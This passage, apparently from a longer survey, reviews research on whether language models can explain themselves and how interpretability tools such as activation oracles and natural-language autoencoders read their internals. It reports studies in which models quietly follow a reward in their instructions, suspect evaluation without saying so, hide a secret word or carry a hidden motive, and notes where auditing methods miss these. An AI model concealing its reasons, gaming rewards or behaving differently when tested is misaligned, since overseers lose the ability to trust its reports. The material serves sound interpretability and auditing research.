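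The tests also cover only situations where the models had no clear reason to misreport. Mayne and colleagues leave open whether a model that explains itself well in those situations would still do so if it could gain from hiding its reasons.

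## Does a model know more about itself than an observer can?

Mayne and colleagues found in tests that a model's own explanations helped observers slightly more than another model's did. They attribute the difference to privileged access, which is information about a model that the model can use and an outside observer cannot. Sarkar (2024), in *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves*, argues that a language model has no such information to draw on when it explains itself.

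A model's explanation of its answer comes from a second run of the same procedure that produced the answer. A real account of the mechanism would have to draw on the weights, activations or training data behind the answer. Sarkar reasons that if the model can't access these during the second run, the explanation can't include any information about them. Sarkar calls such a text an "exoplanation" because it comes from outside the process it is meant to explain. In one example, New York lawyers filed a brief citing court cases that ChatGPT had invented. They had tried to verify the cases by asking ChatGPT, but its reply that the cases were real and listed in legal databases was another output from the same source.

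The argument depends on whether its "if" condition holds. Most language models are transformers, a design that produces each new token using numbers the model computed at earlier positions in the text. Some of the activations behind an answer are therefore still available when the model explains it in the same conversation, but experiments are needed to determine whether the model uses them.

People are not a safe standard of comparison either. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, point to work by the psychologists Nisbett and Wilson (1977), who found that people often confabulate explanations of their own behaviour. Someone who does this may be giving the reason that would seem likely to anyone, in which case an onlooker could have given it too. So it isn't enough for a self-report to sound right, or even to be right. The heart disease example separates three claims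 that the word "introspection" tends to run together:

| Claim | What would have to be true |
|---|---|
| The report is useful | The model names age as decisive, and changing the patient's age does change its answer. |
| The model has privileged access | The model can identify the decisive feature more reliably than an outsider who has the same information about its past answers. |
| The model monitors its own states | Something inside the model represents the fact that age is driving the answer, and the report comes from that representation. |

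### Predicting its own answers

Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*, devised what has become the standard test of privileged access:

1. They run a model on many prompts and record a property of each answer. If the model continues "Near the summits of Mount" with "Fuji", the second character is "u".
2. They fine-tune the model to predict such properties from hypothetical questions, such as what the second character of its response would be. It may not write out the answer or any reasoning first.
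3. They fine-tune a different model on the same number and mix of examples about the first model.
4. They test both models on kinds of prompt that neither met in this training.

The questions are about a property of the answer because a model asked for the whole answer could ignore the hypothetical and answer the prompt. If both models rely only on their training examples, neither should have a consistent advantage.

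Llama 3.1 70B predicted its own behaviour correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o, a more capable model, predicted Llama's behaviour correctly 31.8% of the time. GPT-4o scored 49.4% on itself, and Llama scored 36.6% on GPT-4o. General ability can't explain the advantage, because each model predicted itself better than the other did. In a separate analysis, GPT-4o's accuracy on Llama levelled off at 35.2% after 10,000 examples, so a lack of examples doesn't explain it either. However, GPT-3.5's advantage in predicting itself was only 0.8 percentage points.

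Binder and colleagues then fine-tuned GPT-4o on 1,000 answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to change its behaviour, without asking it anything about itself. On prompts where its answers changed, its predictions of its own answers matched the new ones 35.4% of the time and the old ones 21.7%. A model that had only memorised facts about itself would presumably have kept predicting its old answers.

Later papers summarise this work differently. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, report simply that a model can predict its own behaviour more accurately than another model trained on its outputs. Song and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, stress that the models needed fine-tuning first, and indeed GPT-4o scored only 32.6% before it. Both summaries are accurate, but the advantage also depended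 on the task:

| What the model had to predict | Result |
|---|---|
| A property of a short answer, such as its second character or whether a number is even | The model usually beat the outsider |
| Whether a challenge such as "Are you sure?" would change its answer | No advantage: 74.5% for Llama on itself, 76.5% for GPT-4o on Llama |
| A property of a long answer, such as the sentiment of a film review or the name of a story's main character | The model did no better than always guessing the most common answer |
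| Other tests of self-knowledge, such as coordinating with a copy of itself | No clear benefit from the training |

The "Are you sure?" result matters most for explanations because it concerns whether something will sway the model. Llama's predictions were well above the 50% accuracy expected from guessing, but an outsider that had studied Llama's behaviour could predict it equally well.

Binder and colleagues suggest that the models succeed by self-simulation, in which a model internally works out what it would answer and then identifies the relevant property of that answer. This would explain the failures on film reviews and stories, which are too long to work out before writing the first token. It would also limit the skill's usefulness, because a model that simulated its answer about the older heart patient could predict "heart disease" without any information about whether his age or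 his ST segment was responsible. Anyone who only wants the answer can run the model, as Binder and colleagues acknowledge.

### Being the same model, or only a similar one

Llama and GPT-4o differ in their training data and in many other ways. Song and colleagues object that a model might therefore predict itself better than it predicts another model, even without introspection. A fairer test would have a nearly identical model predict the first one. If it does so as well as the first model predicts itself, the advantage comes from their similarity.

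Researchers tested 21 open models on questions about language, such as whether a sentence is grammatical. They compared the probabilities each model assigned to two sentences to see which it favoured, and they also asked the model in words. If a model's verbal answers drew on its own probabilities, the answers should match those probabilities better than they match a very similar model's. The researchers found no evidence of a closer match. Lederman and Mahowald point out that the models were fairly small and had no special training in predicting themselves.

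The same question arises about Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), who in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* tested whether models can learn to describe their own internal workings. They kept a target model fixed, applied existing interpretability methods to it, and trained copies of the target and other models to predict the results. There were three tasks:

- **Feature description:** A feature here is a direction in the activations that responds to some kind of input. If it responds to "Tokyo", "NYC" and "Paris", a good description is "city names".
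- **Activation patching:** The researchers run the target on "Paris is the capital of", replace some of its activations with those from "Rome is the capital of", and see what happens to the answer. The explainer has to predict the outcome.
- **Input ablation:** The target answers a multiple-choice question that ends with a line such as "Hint: B". The explainer has to predict whether and how the answer would change without the hint.

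The table gives the share of predictions that were exactly right when the target was Qwen3-8B, a small open model.

| Explainer | Activation patching | Input ablation |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 64.0% | 83.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained | 54.1% | 58.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 5.0% | 8.9% |

Training made a large difference. Without it, Qwen predicted in only 8.6% of cases that removing the hint would change its answer, although the researchers had arranged for this to happen in about half of them. A user who asks an ordinary model whether a hint mattered is asking a model that hasn't had this training.

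Li and colleagues interpret the trained copy's lead over Llama as privileged access, but their results on features suggest that resemblance to the target could also explain it. When the target was Llama 3.1 8B, its own copy scored 76.2 out of 100 for the accuracy of its descriptions, while the older Llama 3 8B scored 77.0, the instruction-trained version of the target 77.1, and Qwen3-8B, from another family, 70.3. At least on this task, then, a close relative without privileged access described the target's features as well as the target's own copy did. The researchers propose that an explainer does well when its activations resemble the target's. The table's comparison includes no close relative of Qwen, so it can't separate self-knowledge from resemblance.

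The large gap on hints also seems to conflict with Binder and colleagues' "Are you sure?" result. This may be partly because Llama 3.1 8B is a much weaker comparison model than GPT-4o. The scoring may also contribute, because an exact match requires the answer Qwen would give without the hint, and a copy of Qwen can find that by answering the question. When the score measures only whether a model predicts that the answer would change, the gap shrinks from 25 points to about 17 (87.0 against 70.5).

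Another test is whether a model can estimate its own temperature, the setting that controls how random its sampling is. In *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (2025), Comsa and Shanahan tried this with Google's Gemini. In one case it correctly inferred a low setting from its recent responses, which they count as introspection in a lightweight sense. Song and colleagues replied in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025). According to *In-Context Neurofeedback* (Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues, 2026), Song's team found that models generally reported a high temperature when asked to write a "crazy" sentence and a low one when asked for a "factual" sentence, whatever the real setting. A different model that read the same prompt and sentence could guess the temperature just as accurately.

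A model's correct report of its sampling temperature shows that a self-report can be correct while resting on information an observer also has. It is weaker evidence about other kinds of self-knowledge. The temperature takes effect after the model has computed its probabilities, so the activations behind a token don't contain it, and the model has to infer it from the tokens that follow.

### Planting a concept in the activations

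Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, avoided the problem of public evidence by changing a model's activations directly. The main experiment works like this:

1. Lindsey records the model's activations just before it replies to "Tell me about dust", and subtracts the average for other words. The result is a vector, or list of numbers, that represents the concept of dust.
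2. A prompt informs the model that a researcher can inject "thoughts" into it and will do so in some trials.
3. Lindsey adds the vector to the activations while the model processes the question and replies.
4. A second model judges the reply. It counts as a success only if it is coherent, reports an injected thought before mentioning the concept, and names the concept correctly.

The prompt text is the same with or without an injection, so an observer who reads only the prompt cannot tell whether there was one. By design, then, the model can succeed only if it has privileged access.

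Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials, in which the injected concepts were 50 randomly chosen words. None of the publicly released Claude models reported an injection in 100 trials without one, so the true false-alarm rate is probably below 3%, and guessing can't account for the successes. But 20% is the success rate for the best combination of layer and injection strength among the many Lindsey tried. In one failed trial, where the injected concept was "ocean", the model denied detecting any thought and then added that the ocean was calm.

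To test whether the vectors made the model more likely to say yes to any question, Lindsey injected them while asking unrelated questions to which the model normally answers no. Yes answers did not increase. A more serious limitation for ordinary use is that the prompt had prepared the model for injections. When Lindsey asked only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, 2 of 50 replies suggested awareness of the injected concept. Even successful replies contained details that nobody could check, such as how the thought "felt", and Lindsey warns that the model may have confabulated them.

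In another experiment, Lindsey inserted an out-of-place word, "bread", into Opus 4.1's reply, and in the next turn the model said the word was an accident. When Lindsey also injected the concept of bread into the activations from before that word, the model accepted it as intentional. The model's account of its own output therefore depended on earlier activations, which Sarkar had supposed the model could not access. But the account was false, because Lindsey had written the word, so a model can use internal information and still be wrong about why it produced something.

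### Detecting an injection, or detecting something odd

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel accept that Lindsey's design requires privileged access but deny that it demonstrates monitoring. To monitor its states, they argue, a model would need representations about its other representations, such as one indicating that it had guessed an answer. They imagine a simple rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the activations exceed a certain size. The rule could detect injections reliably without representing anything about what the activations mean.

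Lindsey's trials contained either an injection or nothing unusual, so a general ability to detect anything unusual would have been enough to tell them apart. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel added a "gaslight" condition, in which they told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with a concept but left its activations unchanged. They tested open models because they had no access to the internals of the models Lindsey used.

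Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-32B reproduced Lindsey's pattern, with few false alarms and a fair number of detections, but both also classified gaslight trials as injections. When the researchers added a third answer, that someone had manipulated the prompt, Llama performed near chance and leaned towards reporting an injection, while Qwen3-32B mostly reported that nothing had happened. Gemma 3 27B largely reproduced the original pattern and also failed with three options. Qwen 2.5 72B almost never reported any intervention.

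These failures don't prove that the models don't monitor their internal states. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel point out that a model could monitor the content of a state without being able to tell where the state came from. Claude might also do better than these models. In Lindsey's tests, it could report an injected concept and still copy out the sentence it was reading, so it did not simply confuse the concept with the sentence.

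Lederman and Mahowald add that models can detect an injection without being able to identify the concept. Opus 4.1 did name the concept in its successful trials, which takes more than detecting that something is unusual. However, injecting "dust" also makes a model more likely to produce the word "dust". Once the model has reported a thought and has to say what it is about, it could therefore produce the right word without recognising the concept. Lindsey's rule that the model must report detecting a thought before naming the concept strengthens the evidence for detection more than the evidence for identification.

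Some experiments don't establish privileged access. In a design by Ji-An and colleagues, researchers compute a label for each sentence from a model's activations, show the model some labelled sentences, and ask it to label new ones. Correct labels might seem to show that the model can read its own activations, but Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel found that simple classifiers matched or beat the model using only representations of the words from before the model's layers had processed them. When they used arbitrary labels that no longer followed the meaning of the sentences, Llama's accuracy fell almost to what it would get by always choosing the most common label.

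They found the same in an experiment on conflicts between what a model has learned and what its prompt claims, for instance that Rome is the capital of France. The model had to say which of three levels described the strength of its learned answer. Llama 3 70B was right 46% of the time, and a classifier given only the two names, such as "France" and "Rome", was right 50% of the time. For Gemma 3 27B, the figures were 48% and 57%. The comparison was uneven, because the classifiers trained on up to 450 examples and the models had only 30, but it shows that the names alone contain enough information to match the models' accuracy.

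Ji-An and colleagues also reported that models could control their activations on request. Aoki and colleagues tested this without the public clues. They had four open models repeat one fixed sentence for 50 turns, and after each turn they gave the model a score calculated from its activations. Because the words were fixed, a model could raise its score only by changing its activations. Some settings produced statistically significant effects, but these were small and inconsistent across models and datasets.

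### A tool that only sounds helpful

Models also describe their states when nothing has been injected, for example by reporting that they are stuck or uncertain. *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance* (Szeider, 2026) tested whether such reports stay the same when only the wording around the task changes. GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 had to submit data to a system that rejected every attempt. With each action, the model rated its own "aversiveness" from 1 (at ease) to 7 (maximum distress). It could also call a tool that was described as relieving "processing strain" but only returned a message that the reset was complete.

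After a model used the relief tool, its rating fell by 1.17 points on average, although none of the 200 runs succeeded. Opus 4.5's rating fell by 1.48 points after the relief tool and not at all after a neutral status check. Rewording the tool's reply neutrally made little difference as long as the tool was still described as providing relief. Szeider also told the models to rate only their progress and to treat the tool's language as cosmetic, but this did not suppress the effect in two of the four models.

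The comparison with the status check has a weakness, because the relief tool was described to the model as something to use when strain was high, and a rating taken at a peak tends to fall afterwards anyway. But ratings were also lower over the whole session when the relief tool was available, which a fall from a peak can't easily explain.

Szeider leaves open whether the reports are unfaithful or accurately track an internal state that the wording changes. In either case, the ratings are a poor guide to how the task is going. An observer who had read the tool's description could have predicted the fall without access to the model.

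### Which claims hold up

The strongest evidence is that models can give useful reports on narrow questions when developers have trained them to do so. The evidence for privileged access is weaker. Lindsey's experiment demonstrates it for an artificial state in a minority of trials, but when researchers have compared a model with a closely related one, the related model has done about as well. *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (October 2026) still describes the question as debated. None of these experiments establishes that a model monitors its own states.

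None of them shows that an ordinary model has inside knowledge of why it gave an answer, either. If a model attributes its diagnosis to the patient's age, that explanation deserves about as much trust as the same one from another capable model that has seen the same cases and answers. Changing the age and running the model again would give better evidence than either explanation.

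## How does one model describe what happens inside another?

Instead of relying on the target's words, researchers can give an explainer the target's activations, which may contain information that never appears in the text. In 2023 they began by having a model label single neurons according to the texts that activate them. Activation readers go further and describe in prose the activations from a particular prompt.

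### Labelling a neuron and scoring the label

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, used GPT-4 to describe the neurons of GPT-2 XL, a much smaller and older OpenAI model. Their loop has three steps:

1. **Explain:** GPT-4 reads passages that strongly activate a neuron, with the activation beside each token, and writes a short description of what the neuron responds to.
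2. **Simulate:** GPT-4 reads only the description and some further text, and predicts the neuron's activation on every token.
3. **Score:** The researchers calculate the correlation between the predicted and real activations. A score of 1 is perfect, and 0 means that the predictions carry no information.

In an invented example, the passages in the first step mention nurses and surgeons, and GPT-4 writes "medical staff" as its explanation. A new sentence then shows that the neuron responds to any occupation.

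| | The | nurse | gave | the | plumber | a | bandage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real activation | 0 | 9 | 0 | 0 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Predicted from "medical staff" | 0 | 9 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Predicted from "occupations" | 0 | 9 | 0 | 0 | 9 | 0 | 0 |

"Medical staff" scores 0.61 and "occupations" scores almost 1. Doubling every prediction would change neither score, because a correlation ignores scale.

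The team published descriptions of all 307,200 neurons. According to OpenAI's summary, just over 1,000 of them, or about one in 300, scored at least 0.8, and the vast majority scored poorly. GPT-4 also wrote worse descriptions than people did. Scores improved when GPT-4 had to think of possible counterexamples and revise its description after seeing how the neuron responded to them.

A high score shows only that a description matches the text that activates the neuron. OpenAI gives the example of a neuron that activates on full stops. It might be counting sentences or signalling that the next word needs a capital letter, and the label "full stops" fits both. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) tested GPT-4's descriptions as claims about what the neurons do inside the model. Even the most confident ones had high error rates and little or no causal efficacy.

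### From neurons to features

Many neurons resist a short label because they respond to several unrelated things. Language models represent more concepts than they have neurons in a layer, so the concepts have to share. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that tries to separate them. It rewrites a layer's activations as a sum of learned directions, called features:

activations ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₘdₘ

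Here b is a constant, dᵢ is the direction of feature i, and fᵢ is how strongly that feature is active on the current token. There are far more features than neurons, often 16,000 or more features for one layer. Training rewards an accurate sum but penalises the total of the f values, so most of them are zero on any given token. Researchers hope that each feature then stands for one concept.

The autoencoder's features come without names, so researchers label them with the same kind of loop. EleutherAI, a research group, estimated that labelling 1.5 million GPT-2 features would cost $1,300 with Llama 3.1, compared with about $200,000 with earlier methods.

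An average score that counts all these features equally can make the result look better than it is. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, examined hundreds of sparse autoencoders and found that the features contributing most to the activations were systematically harder to interpret and more likely to duplicate one another.

### SAGE: testing a label before accepting it

The invented label "medical staff" was wrong because its author saw only a few passages and couldn't try others. Han, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *SAGE*, replace this single attempt with an agent that runs experiments. GPT-5 plays every role:

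1. It reads the ten passages that activate a feature most strongly and writes four competing explanations.
2. For each explanation, it writes a new text that should activate the feature if the explanation is right.
3. The system runs the target model on that text and measures the feature's activation.
4. GPT-5 accepts the explanation, rejects it, refines it, or keeps it and tries a different text.
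5. When every explanation has been accepted or rejected, or the turns run out, GPT-5 combines the accepted ones into a final description. A feature that responds to two unrelated things can keep two explanations.

On Neuronpedia, a public website that stores such descriptions, one feature of Qwen3-4B was labelled as a detector of English negative contractions with "n't". When SAGE tested the feature, it activated on "can't" but not on "won't" or "don't". In another case, the existing label mentioned locks that coordinate parallel programs. SAGE confirmed this in several programming languages and found that the sentence "He turned the lock on the door" did not activate the feature.

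Han and colleagues compared SAGE with Neuronpedia's method on four layers of each of three models, with both methods using GPT-5. Generative accuracy measures whether a model can use the explanation to write text that activates the feature. SAGE scored higher in all twelve comparisons, by between 29% and 458% (0.67 against 0.12), and averaged 0.59 against 0.30. Predictive accuracy measures how well the explanation predicts activations on other text. SAGE's lead on this measure was smaller, averaging 0.71 against 0.64, with one tie.

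Generative accuracy favours SAGE, because its agent practises writing text that activates the feature in its loop. It also favours narrow explanations. If a feature responded to "can't" and to five other things, someone who knew only about "can't" could still activate it every time. Predictive accuracy is better at exposing such omissions, so the smaller gain is probably the fairer summary. Each comparison covered only ten features.

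### High scores without reading the explanation

Testing a label requires text in which the feature is active, which can be hard to find. Zhang and Wang describe a feature that is active on only 0.01% of tokens, so a random sample might contain no examples. Researchers therefore select passages in which the feature is active and add others in which it isn't. Chen (2026) found in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* that the way researchers build these test sets can reveal the answers.

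In a common test called fuzzing, a language model reads the explanation and a passage with some tokens marked, and judges whether the marked tokens fit the explanation. In the tests of GPT-2 features stored on Neuronpedia, the passages are 17 tokens long and centred on the strongest activation. In 91% of the passages where the feature is active, the strongest activation falls on the ninth token, and the marks almost always include that token. In the other passages, the marks almost never include the ninth token.

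Chen applied a rule that ignores the explanation and answers yes whenever the ninth token has a mark. On 500 random features, the rule's balanced accuracy was 0.979, compared with 0.838 for the language models that had read the explanations. Guessing would score 0.5. Neuronpedia doesn't store the marks, so Chen rebuilt them from the code. If the code placed the marks in the inactive passages at random, the rule would score 0.880, which is not clearly better than the language models. But a second rule scored 0.969 using only the number of marks, so their positions don't affect its score.

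The simulation scores of Bills and colleagues have a similar weakness. In their data, the five passages that activate each neuron most strongly come first. On a sample of 400 neurons, GPT-4's predictions had an average correlation of 0.160 with the real activations. Simply predicting activity throughout the first five passages and none elsewhere scored higher, at 0.227.

A score of 0.84 looks like strong evidence for an explanation, but a rule that doesn't use the explanation can score higher. These results don't show that the scoring models relied on such rules. GPT-4 had no access to the order of the passages, and in the few fuzzing items where the centre rule gave the wrong answer, the language models rarely made the same mistake.

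Chen also measured simulation scores when the scoring model can't use the position of the peak as a shortcut. A commercial scoring model called Jev averaged 0.478 on Neuronpedia's passages and 0.331 on passages cut from ordinary text at random positions. The two sets also differ in length and composition, so losing the shortcut may not account for the whole drop. When Chen shuffled the explanations among features, Jev's score on the random passages fell to 0.013, which shows that the real explanations carry information. A small model that Chen trained on Neuronpedia's passages depended less on explanations, reaching 83% of its usual score when trained without any.

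Published scores are therefore a poor guide to how good explanations are in absolute terms, but they may still be useful for comparing features. Features that scored well on Neuronpedia's passages mostly scored well on the random ones too (rank correlation 0.73), and Chen's test did not show that the shortcut changes the ranking. SAGE's predictive gains are more reliable than the accuracies themselves, because they come from a comparison on the same kind of test data. Its generative accuracy avoids this particular problem, because the test text is new and the target model supplies the activations. Chen recommends publishing every score alongside that of the best rule that ignores the explanation.

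### Activation oracles: asking questions about activations

A label such as "occupations" describes one feature across many texts. Someone investigating a particular answer needs to know what the model represented at that moment, across thousands of features at once. An activation oracle answers questions about this, such as "Is this a positive sentiment?", from recorded activations that researchers insert at placeholders in its prompt. In *Activation Oracles*, the activations usually come from a layer halfway through the target, and the prompt gives the layer's number. After the oracle's second layer, the researchers add each recorded activation v to the oracle's own activation h at the matching placeholder, scaled to the same length:

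h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v/‖v‖

An ordinary model interprets such input poorly, so the researchers fine-tuned the oracle on about a million examples. Some were questions about the target's hidden instructions, some were yes/no questions about a text, and some required the oracle to reproduce up to 20 tokens from just before or after the recorded ones.

The hardest tests concern information that appears nowhere in the prompt. In one, researchers had trained 20 models to give hints about a secret word without stating it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method of reading a model's internals. In another, they trained models on biographies of invented people, then prompted them with only a name. Oracles for three open models identified facts such as the person's favourite food about 14% of the time, and one for Claude 3.5 Haiku did so 35% of the time. The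 open models themselves answered correctly more than 80% of the time when asked directly.

These results show that oracles can extract information that isn't in the text. But most of their answers were wrong, and a reader can't tell from an answer alone whether it is correct. The oracles weren't trained to express uncertainty, so they usually answer even when they have little evidence.

*Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* found that oracles often gave answers too vague to prove wrong, and confidently invented details when pressed. It attributes many of their apparent successes to text inversion, in which the oracle works out the surrounding text from the activations and answers from that text. Suppose an oracle reports that the target model is thinking about heart disease. If the activations come from a patient's profile, the oracle may only have recovered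 the words "ST segment" and inferred the topic from them, as anyone with the transcript could have done.

An oracle's answers also depend on how a question is worded. Researchers at Anthropic found that simple rewording shifted their oracles' scores by up to 10% in either direction. Some oracles also tend to answer no, whatever the question. In a test of whether a model was flattering its user, one oracle scored 50%, the same as guessing. But the probabilities it gave to "yes" contained information that its stated answers left out. When one case where yes was correct and one where no was correct are picked at random, the first has the higher probability of "yes" 83% of the time.

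*When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* reports a more troubling failure, in which an oracle built from a model trained to hide a word was very poor at recovering that word. The oracle in the earlier test was built from the model as it was before the secrecy training. An auditor who suspects that a model is hiding something may not have that earlier version.

### Attempts to improve the oracles

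Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, attribute some of these failures to the training questions. Many were about details that the activations may not contain, which teaches an oracle to guess. They replaced these with questions written by Claude Sonnet 4.6, which split a target's chain of thought in two and wrote a question about the second part. The question had to be hard to answer from the text of the first part but plausibly answerable from its activations. They also gave the oracle activations from five layers, used more text written by the target itself, and added the activations more strongly.

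On Bauer and colleagues' own benchmark, where 0 is chance, the score rose from 0.244 to 0.435, and the new questions produced the largest single gain. A score for avoiding invented details rose from 68.8% to 84.6%, but this change is hard to interpret because the new questions also made answers more specific, and errors are easier to detect in specific answers. Bauer and colleagues call the gains in capability marginal and those in ease of use substantial, and say that the oracles still hallucinate frequently.

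Their most practical remedy, which requires no training, is to ask the oracle the same question ten times and keep the answer only if at least eight replies agree. The table scales their results on the secret-word test to 1,000 questions.

| | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reply | 466 | 534 | 0 |
| At least eight of ten agree | 183 | 11 | 806 |

Agreement therefore works as a rough measure of confidence, but relying on it leaves four in five questions unanswered. It can't reveal an error that the oracle makes every time, such as always answering no.

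Bauer and colleagues also found that when Qwen3-8B was about to abandon a line of reasoning, the original oracle explained why more accurately from the last 50 tokens' activations than Qwen did from the full text. But the oracle scored only 2.1 out of 5, and 1.3 when it had just the final token's activations.

### Natural-language autoencoders: rebuilding the activation from the text

An oracle needs training questions with known answers, and a question can suggest an answer. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) avoids both problems by using two copies of the target model. The verbalizer writes a description of a single activation, and the reconstructor tries to rebuild the activation from that description alone. The method resembles the loop of Bills and colleagues, but it also uses the score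 to train both models.

1. Both copies first learn from summaries of text written by Claude Opus 4.5. The verbalizer learns to produce the summary from the activation, and the reconstructor learns the reverse.
2. The verbalizer then writes descriptions of new activations, and the reconstructor rebuilds each activation from its description.
3. Reinforcement learning makes the verbalizer more likely to write descriptions that lead to accurate rebuilds. The reconstructor learns from its errors at the same time.

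The measure of success is the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − (average squared error of the rebuilt activation) / (average squared error of always guessing the mean activation)

The score was 0.3 to 0.4 after the first step and 0.6 to 0.8 by the end. A score of 0.7 means the remaining error is 30% of the error from always guessing the mean. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* reports a similar score, 0.7, for an independently trained version on Qwen.

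In one test, Claude Opus 4.6 had to name an odd number, but its instructions contained a formula that rewarded even ones. It almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward, but the descriptions of its activations did. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "rewarded" to "penalised" in a description, converted both versions back into activations, and added the difference to Opus's activations at one token. Opus then gave odd numbers much more often than after a random change of the same kind. The edit didn't mention odd numbers as the better choice, so it probably changed something Opus was using to decide. This is stronger evidence than a plausible description alone, because it connects the description to the answer.

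### Text that identifies an activation without describing it

The training rewards any text from which the reconstructor can rebuild the activation, even if that text is false or unreadable. In early experiments that skipped the training on summaries, some verbalizers produced garbled text while their FVE kept rising.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for hidden codes in the finished version by shuffling the points in its descriptions, rewording them and translating them into French. The FVE fell only slightly, so most of the information seems to be in the text's ordinary meaning.

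A description that uses words in their ordinary sense can still be false. One description quoted the phrase "Wearing my white jacket" from a prompt that contained nothing like it. Another described a passage about Korean historical records and named a chronicle that the passage didn't mention. Verbalizers made false claims about the prompt at a substantial rate, and training did not reduce that rate.

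The Korean example suggests why. The wrong chronicle's name still indicates that the text is about Korean history, which helps the reconstructor rebuild roughly the right activation. When the researchers deleted claims one at a time, deleting a true claim made the reconstruction worse by the most on average, but deleting a false claim on the right topic did more damage than deleting an unrelated one. The reward therefore gives the verbalizer some incentive to keep a false detail. *Fixing rewards for NLA to reduce confabulation*, a forum post written ahead of a full paper, proposes changing the reward for this reason.

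For now, readers can guard against false claims only by reading carefully. Claims about the general theme are more reliable than names or quotations, and a claim is more likely to be true if it recurs in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens. The evidence for both patterns comes from claims about the prompt, which anyone can check. Nobody can check claims about what the model was thinking in the same way, and these may be less reliable.

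Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tracked progress in training with five tests, one of which checks whether a description reveals a user's occupation. They acknowledge that a language model given the full prompt would probably do well on all five. The tests can show that one verbalizer is better than another, but not that its descriptions add anything to what a reader could learn from the transcript.

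On 26% of problems in SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems for testing AI models, descriptions indicated that Opus 4.6 suspected, without saying so, that it was being evaluated, according to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026). The figure for ordinary conversations was below 1%. Making test prompts more realistic tended to lower the rate, and strengthening the model's internal representation of being tested raised it. The researchers read 50 random tokens from each response and counted the response if any one description mentioned an evaluation. Reading more tokens could therefore only raise the percentages, which don't measure how sure the model was.

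In a test of whether the model would resort to blackmail, this method found suspicion less often than it appeared openly in the model's own reasoning. The 50 tokens could easily miss a short remark in a response thousands of tokens long, and even descriptions of tokens next to such remarks didn't mention the suspicion. The results also depend on the layer. When auditors investigated a model with a hidden motive, a verbalizer for a layer near the middle revealed the motive, but one for a later layer revealed only some of the resulting habits. Reading every token at several layers would reduce the risk of missing something, but this is impractical for long transcripts because a verbalizer writes hundreds of tokens for each activation.

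## How does one model explain another by experimenting on its inputs?

An explainer model can also work without activations, by comparing the target's answers to different inputs. In the simplest version, researchers choose the inputs and the explainer only interprets the results.

### Explaining from a fixed set of examples

Kroeger, Ley and colleagues (2023), in *In-Context Explainers*, used GPT-4 to explain small classifiers, including one that sorted defendants by whether they were likely to commit a violent crime if released on bail. For each case, they made many small random changes to the features and recorded the classifier's outputs. They then gave GPT-4 just 16 of these altered cases with their outputs and asked it to rank the most important features. The sample prompts label the features A, B, C and so on, so GPT-4 had to rank them from the numbers rather than from their names.

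The researchers scored each ranking by slightly changing the top features and measuring how far the classifier's output moved, then doing the same with the remaining features. When both had only 16 examples, GPT-4's rankings were about as faithful as those of LIME, an established method that fits a simple linear model to altered inputs. With its usual 1,000 examples, LIME identified the important features of a linear classifier almost perfectly. GPT-4 did better when the prompt listed the change in each feature instead of its new value, so it didn't have to subtract.

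Sixteen examples can easily mislead GPT-4. If age and income rise together in most of them, GPT-4 cannot tell from the prompt which of the two changed the output, and it cannot request another case.

Sometimes the language model only turns the feature scores from a method such as SHAP into prose. The prose may be easier to read, but it can't be more faithful than the scores, and the model may add reasons that the scores don't contain.

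Input-output examples can also show how two models differ. In *VERBA* (Doda, Javaji and Zhu, 2025), a language model reads sample cases with two classifiers' outputs and describes where the classifiers disagree. A second language model then reads the description, some new cases and one classifier's outputs, and predicts the other classifier's outputs. The classifiers in each pair were about equally accurate but disagreed on 15% to 30% of cases.

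In one set of pairs, both models were decision trees that predicted whether blood donors would return, and they disagreed on 20% to 25% of donors. With descriptions by Gemini 2.0 Flash, the observer was right on 70% of the disagreements and 83% of the agreements, or about 80% overall. An observer that ignored the description and copied the outputs it already had would score between 75% and 80% overall but get every disagreement wrong, so the 70% is more informative than the overall score.

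When the prompt also contained the trees' decision rules, Gemini's figures rose to 75% and 94%, or about 90% overall, which is higher than copying can achieve. Supplying the weights of simple neural networks helped much less. Doda and colleagues tested only small classifiers of tabular data, and nobody can write out a language model's rules as they can a decision tree's.

### CHIVE: an agent that designs its own edits

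Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, give the explainer control of the experiment. Their system, CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits), looks for odd behaviour in a language model's ordinary conversations and then tests what causes it. It has four steps:

1. **Sample:** The target model answers tens of thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations with chatbots, 30 times each.
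2. **Screen:** An investigator model, usually Claude Opus 4.6, reads the responses and flags unexpected behaviour that appears in at least 30% of them. It also writes a yes/no question that can detect the behaviour in a single response. This question stays fixed from then on.
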